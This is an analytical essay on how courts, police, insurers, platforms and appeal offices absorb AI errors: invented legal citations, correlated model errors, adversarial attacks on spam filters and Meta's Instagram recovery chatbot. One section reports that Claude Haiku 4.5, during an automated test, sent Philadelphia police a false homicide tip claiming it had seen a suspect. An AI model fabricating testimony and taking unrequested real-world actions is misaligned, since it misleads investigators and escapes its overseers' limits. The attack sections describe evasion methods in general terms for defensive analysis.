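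*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, so the database grew by about five entries a day between the two counts.

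The count misses invented citations that nobody noticed and includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It can also rise because judges have started checking for invented citations. Even so, the increase is too large to ignore, and products made for lawyers have not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering.

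An invented citation looks real because it has a plausible name, court and date, but it is easy to expose by searching for it. This is often easier than showing that a lawyer has misread a genuine case. Invented quotations from genuine cases are harder to spot, because a reader who searches will find the case and may not check the quotation.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing contained quotations that didn't exist. After learning this, the lawyer only deleted the quotation marks, so the corrected filing still misdescribed the cases. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

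If someone finds an invented citation before the judge rules, the court can remove most of the harm. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck citations to two fictitious cases from a criminal appeal brief, along with the accompanying arguments, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. If nobody notices, an invented precedent could influence a judgment, as a badly misread real one always could. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, a 2026 account of cases from 35 countries, adds a newer harm, to the reputations of judges falsely credited with invented opinions.

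Courts do best on answerability. The Nebraska lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section and could not explain where the cases came from. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court never established their origin, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. Under a rule like this, the institution doesn't have to prove what caused each error.

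Sanctions can also compensate the people who catch the errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Judges do not always sanction every lawyer who broke the rules. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, sparing a third who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

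Learning has been slower. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such filings have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

A court can therefore absorb a single invented citation about as well as an ordinary bad one. The main difference is that it may have to absorb more of them, because a lawyer once had to invent a fake case deliberately but can now file several without knowing it. Each one takes up an opponent's or a judge's time, and judges already complain that invented citations distract them from the merits.

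### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model generated example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described a killing and had a form for submitting information.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The article reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

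At first sight, the police absorbed this error as they would have absorbed a person's. Anyone can send a tip line a mistaken or invented story, so it needs some way to sort its messages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the system marked this one as spam and never forwarded it to the police. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the incidents it had found had minimal real-world impact, and the police account supports that judgment for this incident.

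We can't tell from one message how reliably the system stops false tips, though. A filter that discards a vague tip from a model might also discard a vague but genuine one from a frightened witness, and the police would not know they had missed it.

Anthropic was much slower to notice. It found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then and called the delay "unacceptable". If the message had reached a detective, it could have misdirected an investigation for more than eleven weeks before anyone corrected it.

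At worst, a false tip from either a person or a model can lead detectives to pursue an innocent person while the trail goes cold. But a human tipster usually has some connection to the case or a motive, which a detective can ask about. The model reached the page by chance, so knowing which cases attract false tips would not have helped. An automated test can also visit many sites, and in a separate incident an Anthropic model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

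Anthropic accepted responsibility once it found the tip. It notified the police, began changing its training methods, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. But the quoted message did not mention AI or Anthropic, so an officer who doubted it would have had no reason to call the company.

The proposal assumes that an institution chooses to introduce an AI system and can prepare for its errors. The Philadelphia police had not introduced one and had only a spam filter. Anthropic had logs of what its model had done and could have caught the mistake the next morning by checking them.

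## Errors that happen together

Institutions prepare to correct about as many errors as they usually see. A benefits office hires enough staff to handle the usual number of complaints, and an insurer sets aside enough money for the usual number of claims. This works when errors are roughly independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Some clerks have a bad day while others have a good one, so the total stays close to its average.

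Correlated errors tend to happen together because they share a cause, such as the fault that disrupted Gmail's spam checks in January 2026. An AI system with correlated errors can have the same error rate as the old process and still overwhelm the people who correct its mistakes. Statisticians write the correlation between two errors as ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always happen together.

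### Twenty errors a day, on average

Suppose an office makes n decisions a day, each with probability p of being wrong, so the average number of errors is n × p. Count a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0. Each decision then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p). The variance of the daily total is therefore

Var = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

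With 1,000 decisions a day and a 2% error rate, the average is 20 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the variance is 19.6 and the standard deviation is about 4.4, so most days have between 11 and 29 errors. If ρ is 0.1, the bracket equals 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to about 44. A correlation of 0.1 has such a large effect because it applies to almost half a million pairs of decisions.

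In a hypothetical example of this spread, the system gets 1% of its decisions wrong on 19 days out of 20, which is about 10 errors a day. On the twentieth day, perhaps because of a faulty update or a redesigned form, it gets 21% wrong, or about 210. The average is still 20 errors a day, and ρ is just under 0.1. A team that can correct 40 errors a day has time to spare on most days but leaves about 170 people waiting on the bad one. A trial that missed the bad day would give an error rate of 1%, half the true rate.

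### What a second reader adds

Many institutions catch mistakes by having a second person look, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. Suppose each reader misses 5% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.6, this is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475, or about 3.1%. Out of 10,000 cancers, the pair would miss 310 instead of 25. The clinic still pays for a full second reading, but the second reader catches fewer than four in ten of the cancers that the first one missed.

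People's errors are correlated too, because some tumours are faint and radiologists learn from similar textbooks. An institution should therefore compare the new pair of readers with the old pair, not with an ideal one. If two radiologists' errors had a correlation of 0.2, about 1.2% of cancers would get past both of them. Replacing one radiologist with software that raised the correlation to 0.6 would more than double that share, even if the software were as accurate as the person it replaced.

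A similar calculation limits what an institution gains by asking many copies of a model and combining their answers. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, then N answers are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%, and using forty copies did not help.

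Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues traced part of the problem to a common training step that teaches a model to favour preferred answers. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. They tested only fairly small open models, so the exact figures may not carry over to the leading systems.

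Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied larger but older models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that found error correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 among human forecasters.

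The comparison is rough because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the 0.77 would appear even between forecasters with nothing in common. Spiro also compared errors by topic and found that people's mistakes already resembled the models' before ChatGPT's launch. With only five topics, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that models learn human biases from human writing. If so, a human reviewer may share some of a model's biases and miss the errors they cause.

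### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
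|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A hospital that buys two products to check each other could unknowingly get two nearly identical models.

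Shared mistakes also make a model less reliable at grading another model. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. People who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney, without copying from one another. Errors also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all cases are so easy that two models always get them right, and each model gets 40% of the rest wrong, independently of the other. Each has an overall error rate of 20%, and both fail on 8% of cases, twice the 4% we would expect if we ignored difficulty.

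Garg later co-wrote the main statement of this objection, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). It reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once ability and difficulty were accounted for, most of the correlation in the Helm data disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

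They also warn that this result may be misleading, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the AI models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no unexplained correlation. It appeared once they added models from other companies that did well on some of the same questions. They saw a similar effect with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes.

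Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for Helm, which covers a narrower range of models. The Hugging Face data were clearer. The models there fell into two groups, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at. From this, they concluded that some real monoculture exists. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors.

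An institution can work out how many errors will get past a second model without settling this dispute. In the example with easy and hard cases, both models fail on 8% of cases whatever the reason. The reason matters when choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for everyone, the institution needs better information about it, such as another scan. If only one family of models finds it hard, a different model or a person could catch the mistake.

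Newer measurements do not all agree. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They scored shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, after adjusting for wrong answers that most models tend to give. The average score was about 0.17 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.09 for the least similar. They calculated the chance level from each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could still account for some of the shared errors above chance.

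Tieman and Markou judged how similar models were by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. A file containing two models' answers compresses to a smaller size if the models write in similar patterns. They corrected for patterns that remained after shuffling the text. Comparing the meaning of the answers was much less useful for predicting which models would fail together. A buyer could use the compression method to look for a second model without access to its inner workings, though the researchers have not yet tested whether pairs chosen this way catch more errors.

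*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives a narrower example of a shared bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, covering features such as writing direction. The four models come from American and Chinese companies, but their errors leaned the same way on the same features.

By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Claude and Gemini were also the best performers, so accurate models do not always make the same errors. Because results vary this much, different brand names are poor evidence that two models err independently. An institution should run both candidate models on its own past cases and count how many they both get wrong.

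### When every employer uses the same model

If one employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant can try another. The labour market absorbs many hiring errors this way without anybody organising it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities, though a single arbitrary rejection by an algorithm usually is not one.

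Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty employers each used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If employers had picked independently at random, an applicant would have had a 0.75²⁰ (about 0.3%) chance of getting no interview. With the models, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were probably a poor fit for the job, and employers should agree to reject them, so only part of the 20% represents shared error.

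Employers that train their own models can still have this problem if they use the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by chance in the training process from those caused by gaps in the data. Training again can correct the first kind. As an example of the second, if one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, a random sample of 1,000 past applicants has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject such applicants. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance of missing them to 0.7%.

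A shared algorithm can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt an algorithm more accurate than their own staff. In an invented example, two employers choose in random order, each hiring one of three applicants. Two applicants are equally good and one is bad. Each employer's staff rank the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. A shared algorithm never ranks the bad applicant first, but ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%. The table gives an employer's chance of hiring the bad applicant.

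| The employer uses | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 26% | 30% |
| The algorithm | 11% | 27.5% |

An employer lowers its own risk by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and the risk for each rises from 26% to 27.5%. The employer who hires second has to take the next name on the same list, even if the list is wrong about that applicant. With a separate ranking, that employer would have assessed the remaining applicants independently.

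Applicants may do better on average under monoculture, where employers all use the same algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms employers use. An applicant the shared algorithm rates highly gets many offers and can take the best. In their model, everyone hired under monoculture gets their first choice. Those who do worse are employers, who hire weaker people, and strong applicants whom the algorithm underrates.

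The simulation by Kim and colleagues partly supports this. When all the employers used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, and employers hired the fewest top-rated applicants. But employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

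Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further and reject the claim that monoculture shuts more people out, though they agree that independent judgments can bring more information to a market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

These replies work well for jobs, where somebody has to fill each vacancy, but less well for decisions without a fixed number of places. A bank can refuse everyone below a certain credit score, and a platform can ban every account above a certain risk score. If all banks use one model and it scores a thousand people too low, no bank has unfilled places that would force it to reconsider them. Creel and Hellman's worry is strongest in such cases.

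### Insuring against the same mistake

Insurers absorb losses by pooling them, which depends heavily on the losses being independent. If 1,000 businesses each have a 2% chance of a €1 million AI failure in a given year, claims average €20 million. The standard deviation, calculated as for the 1,000 daily decisions, is €4.4 million if the failures are independent and €44 million if ρ is 0.1. An insurer that wants to cover claims up to three standard deviations above the average needs about €33 million in the first case and €153 million in the second.

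Selling more policies makes the average loss predictable only if failures are independent. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below √0.1, or about 32%, of the standard deviation for a single policy, however many businesses sign up.

Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording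 for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

Other companies have started to sell the missing cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This kind of policy works well when a fault affects a single client. But if a developer's update makes one model worse for hundreds of clients, they may all claim in the same month, so the insurer also has to limit how many of its policies depend on that model.

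These exclusions can leave an AI error uninsured even when it looks identical to a legacy error that was covered. Suppose a clinic's insurance has always paid for a receptionist's booking mistakes. If the clinic replaces the receptionist with a chatbot and its new policy excludes AI, the same mistake does the same harm, but the clinic has to pay the compensation itself.

### Recalling every copy at once

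Car recalls show that institutions can also absorb errors that share a cause. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has an advantage over most carmakers because it manages its own fleet and can stop every car at once.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

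The same article gives Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A few weeks without freeway rides would not cancel out that large benefit. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence about an unusual situation such as a closed road, where many cars running the same software may all go wrong.

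If a human driver ignores a road closure, the police deal with that driver and everyone else keeps driving. But after several Waymo cars did so, California had reason to suspect that the whole fleet would do the same. The pause in freeway service was fairly easy to absorb because passengers could take slower streets or find a human driver. If one company's driverless cars carried most freeway traffic, an equally sensible pause would leave a city short of transport.

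Waymo can correct a shared fault across its whole fleet with one software change, just as a single correction can fix the double-counted wages at the benefits office. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to trace to its source and remove when employers share one algorithm than when the outcome depends on many algorithms and the order in which employers hire.

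A company has to find a correction before it can send it to every car. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until a fix exists, the company has to choose between keeping cars with a known fault on the road and withdrawing some or all of the service. A correction can also introduce a new mistake, which would reach every car as quickly as the repair. Sending the correction to a small part of the fleet first takes longer, but it gives engineers a chance to notice a new mistake while most cars are still running the old version.

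## Errors that an attacker chooses

An adversarial error is one that someone deliberately provokes because they gain from it, as when a spammer words a message so that the filter lets it through. Institutions have always dealt with forgers and impostors as well as honest mistakes, so a system that people can fool may still fit the proposal. But its measured error rate becomes a poor guide to how many errors to expect. Testers usually measure that rate on ordinary cases, while an attacker looks for an unusual case that the system gets wrong and then uses it as often as possible.

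### A thousand attempts at a small weakness

Suppose each attempt to fool a system succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). After 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%.

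The attempts have to differ, because a filter that rejects a message will usually reject an identical copy. Attackers can also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may have better odds than the formula assumes.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At €0.10 per attempt and a p of 0.1%, an attacker will spend €100 on average to find a method that works. The attacker loses money if the method works only once and brings in €20, but if it works against every copy of the system and brings in €20 each time, the attack is profitable from the sixth victim onwards. Other people can then copy the method without paying for the search.

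### Twenty years of evading spam filters

Spammers have looked for such methods for as long as filters have existed. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer adapts to the filter and the filter's designer tries to anticipate the changes. A year later, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied the effect of padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarizes their finding that adding a fairly small number of easily found words could get about half of the blocked spam through.

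Padding spam with innocent words can get it past Graham's scoring formula, because a word with a spam probability of 0.01 exactly cancels one with 0.99. His proposal to give each user a separate filter offers some protection. The words that look innocent in a nurse's mail differ from those in a banker's, so a spammer would need a different list for each recipient.

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested whether newer filters resist such changes better. They trained six neural-network filters and altered the test messages in various ways. On a collection of emails from Enron, the filters were 97–99% accurate before the attacks. In the worst case, accuracy fell to about 54%. That attack also inserted text into legitimate emails, which a spammer usually can't do, so the figure overstates the danger to a real inbox. Replacing words with synonyms did much less damage, and every filter remained at least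 about 94% accurate.

Practising on one filter can help an attacker against others, though by very different amounts. The researchers used one filter to help choose which words to attack, and that filter's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4%. The same kind of attack reduced the accuracy of a filter of a different design from 97.3% to 55.4%, while the other four filters stayed between 76% and 89%.

Filters built on language models have weaknesses too. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained spam filters from two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The filters worked well on ordinary spam but were susceptible to attacks that used words chosen to fool a much simpler filter.

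*SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested larger models on text messages. Without any examples, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 0.2% of legitimate messages but missed 14% of the spam. Mixtral, an open model, reached 98.6% accuracy after training on labelled messages, and such training also made models harder to fool with altered messages. Language models also did better than older filters when both were trained on old spam and tested on recent spam.

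Developers have since replaced all these models with better ones, so the exact scores matter little now. The experiments also tested the filters against a fixed set of attacks, whereas real spammers keep changing their messages and real providers keep changing their filters.

### Why email can absorb most of this

Gmail reportedly blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At that rate, a spammer who sends a million messages could still expect about 1,000 to arrive. Email remains usable because most of those messages earn the sender almost nothing and do little harm before users' reports help the provider block similar ones.

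Rewording a message doesn't get a spammer past every barrier. A shared blocklist stops known senders whatever they write, and authentication makes it harder to send mail in another organisation's name. Replacing a blocked address raises the cost of each attempt. Tang and Li add that a message that passes the filter still has to convince its reader. Words that fool the software may look odd enough to make that reader suspicious.

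These defences handle bulk advertising far better than attacks in which one success is worth a lot. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or information. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite FBI figures of 21,489 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses for 2023, or about $135,000 per complaint. For that much money, it can be worth spending weeks on a single message, and the victim may never get the payment back.

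### The Instagram support chatbot

Institutions also need ways to correct their own mistakes, and attackers can exploit those. A platform's account recovery service, for example, lets people back in when the normal login fails. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) reports that Meta officially launched an AI support assistant in the United States and Canada in March 2026. Within weeks, hackers were using AI-assisted recovery to take over Instagram accounts.

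Meta explained the fault in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. Users locked out of their accounts could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug, the software didn't check that the email address belonged to the account, so a hacker could have the link sent to their own address. The hackers couldn't get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

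Hackers got into about 20,000 of the roughly 34,000 affected Instagram accounts and changed the user names of more than 3,500, according to internal Meta documents cited in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). Meta told Maine's attorney general that it had notified 20,225 people (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). The true number of break-ins may be somewhat lower, because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners.

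The most visible damage was also the easiest to undo. Barack Obama's old White House account, which had been silent since 2017, posted insults about President Trump. People noticed immediately, and Meta could secure the account. But if hackers read private messages, Meta can't undo that, and it says it doesn't know what information they saw.

Once a hacker changed a user name, anyone could register the old one, so Meta could not restore it with a simple password reset. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers claimed to have taken short names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

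Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the exposure from 17 April to 31 May. Meta discovered the problem on the last day, 44 days after the exposure began, just as instructions were spreading on Telegram. It turned off the tool the same day and cancelled unused reset links. It also made affected users verify their identity and choose new passwords. Containment was quick once it began, though Whittaker notes that some people reported further hacks afterwards.

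Meta blames a missing check in a separate part of the software, not the AI. This is probably right. The hackers apparently didn't need clever arguments, so a chatbot with better judgment might have sent the same links. But Meta had connected the chatbot to a system that could give away accounts, and anyone assessing the deployment has to include that system's errors. The obvious safeguard is to make the software verify account ownership whatever the chatbot decides.

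Meta also credits its AI support programs with a 30% rise in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in 2025. The rise could reflect better support or more hacked accounts. Takeovers were already a serious problem before the chatbot, so returning to the old support process would not have solved it. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general told Meta of a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about takeovers (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*).

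### What a call centre does differently

Fraudsters have long telephoned support staff and pretended to be customers. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security says chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and just as open to trickery. In that sense, handing an account to an impostor is a legacy error. The main difference, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), is that software can repeat a mistake that one employee might make, around the clock, for anyone who finds the right request.

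Suppose a fraudster's call takes 20 minutes and fools the agent 2% of the time. Taking over one account then requires 50 calls on average, or about 17 hours, and taking over 34,000 accounts would require around 280 years of full-time work. With a flaw that works every time, each account might take a few minutes, and many people can exploit the flaw at once.

Human staff also vary, so an impostor has to start again with each agent, and one of them may become suspicious and warn the others. But variety can also help the impostor. If 99 agents in a call centre never fall for a trick and one always does, an impostor who calls 100 times and is connected at random each time has a 63% chance of reaching the one who does. Calling repeatedly gives no such advantage against a system that always checks ownership correctly.

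As with Waymo's fleet, one change can fix every copy of the software. Meta closed the route for everyone within a day of discovering it, faster than any manager could retrain thousands of support agents. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and its victims may be complaining through the same support system that the attackers are using.

### False reports against a rival

Platforms rely on users to report posts that their software has missed. Someone who wants a competitor's account banned can file false reports against it, perhaps from many accounts.

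Treating each report as separate evidence is dangerous when one person can file several. Suppose 1% of posts of some kind break the rules, and an honest user is three times as likely to report a violation as an innocent post. Five independent reports multiply the odds of a violation by 3⁵, or 243, raising them from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71%. If one rival filed all five, the reports are not evidence of a violation, because the rival would have reported an innocent post just as readily. The probability is still 1%, but software that counts reports would rate the post as a probable violation.

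A platform can give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones. Both measures are sensible, but an attacker can open new accounts. If the platform responds by distrusting every new account, it will also ignore honest newcomers who report real abuse.

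Attackers can also get an account banned by breaking into it, as happened to Athenia Rodney's group. Constantin reports that Rodney describes the group's own content as family-friendly. An appeal can repair this harm if the reviewer considers who controlled the account at the time, but a reviewer who looks only at the content may confirm the ban.

Spam filters have a similar weakness because they learn from the mail they receive. Research summarised by Hotoğlu and colleagues found that attackers could make one filter useless by getting misleading messages into its training data. Designers could stop the broad attack by rejecting training messages that made the filter worse. They had more difficulty with attackers who knew enough to target particular messages. Such an attack could send a rival company's bid to the customer's spam folder.

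### Limiting what an attacker can gain

Some errors attract few attackers. Nobody profits when a surgical team leaves a sponge inside a patient, so a hospital can learn a lot from how often it happens. Where somebody does profit, the total harm is roughly

successful attacks per day × days until the repair × harm per success.

The Instagram attacks affected an average of about 770 accounts a day over 44 days, though the pace probably varied. At that average, noticing the flaw after one day would have spared more than 33,000 accounts, even if the chatbot had not improved.

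Limiting the number of attempts mainly slows the search for a weakness. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, five attempts on one account succeed about 0.5% of the time. An attacker who makes five attempts on each of 34,000 accounts would still get into about 170 of them, so the company also has to monitor total attempts across all accounts. The limit gives no protection against someone who has a method that works on the first attempt.

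Delays can make an attacker's success easier to reverse. A platform could send a warning to the old recovery address and wait a day before accepting a new one, so that the real owner can object before losing the account. People who have lost their old address would also have to wait the extra day, which is reasonable for an account that supports a business but may be excessive for one that its owner barely uses.

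Institutions can check these defences before launch by paying skilled people to attack the system. The most useful findings are how much effort the first success took, whether the same method worked again, and how long staff took to notice. A deployment can match the old process if attempts are costly or limited, the harm from each success is small and reversible, and staff can change the defences faster than attackers can spread a working method. Bulk spam largely meets these conditions. Meta's recovery tool met none of them for accounts without two-factor authentication.

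## More errors than the correction process can handle

When Meta found the flaw in its Instagram recovery tool, it could stop further thefts by switching the tool off. Most wrong decisions take more work to correct. Someone has to read each file, ask for missing documents and decide again, and an institution has a limited number of people who can do this. An AI system can have a lower error rate than the old process and still give these people more work, because it makes far more decisions.

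### How a more accurate system creates a backlog

Let N be the number of decisions an institution makes each day and e the share it gets wrong. Let a be the share of wrong decisions that someone contests, and μ (mu) the number of cases reviewers can settle in a day. The reviewers keep up only if

N × e × a ≤ μ.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 5% wrong, which is 50 mistakes. If people contest 20% of them, the reviewers receive 10 cases a day, and a team that can settle 15 has time to spare. The office then buys a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 2% wrong. If people still contest 20% of the mistakes, the reviewers receive 400 cases a day. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the backlog grows by 385 cases a day. After 30 days it contains 11,550 cases, and someone who appeals then will wait about two years (11,550 / 15 = 770 days). Without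 more reviewers, the office could avoid a backlog only if the system's error rate were 0.075% or lower.

People also appeal against correct decisions. If they contest a share c of those, the condition becomes

N × [e × a + (1 − e) × c] ≤ μ.

With c at 1%, the original office receives another 9.5 cases a day, and the total of 19.5 is already more than its reviewers can settle. The larger system would receive another 980 a day. Reviewers can't skip the hopeless appeals, because they have to read an appeal to know it is hopeless.

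An institution can also meet the condition only because a is low, which leaves most errors uncorrected. Suppose people contest only 0.5% of the larger system's 2,000 daily errors. The reviewers receive 10 cases a day and seem to keep up, while 1,990 errors a day go uncorrected. An empty appeals queue is therefore reassuring only if the institution has also checked uncontested decisions. The condition also uses averages, so reviewers need some spare time for days with more errors than usual.

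### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Until August 2015, the agency could use it to accuse people of benefit fraud, fine them and collect the money without any employee looking at the case.

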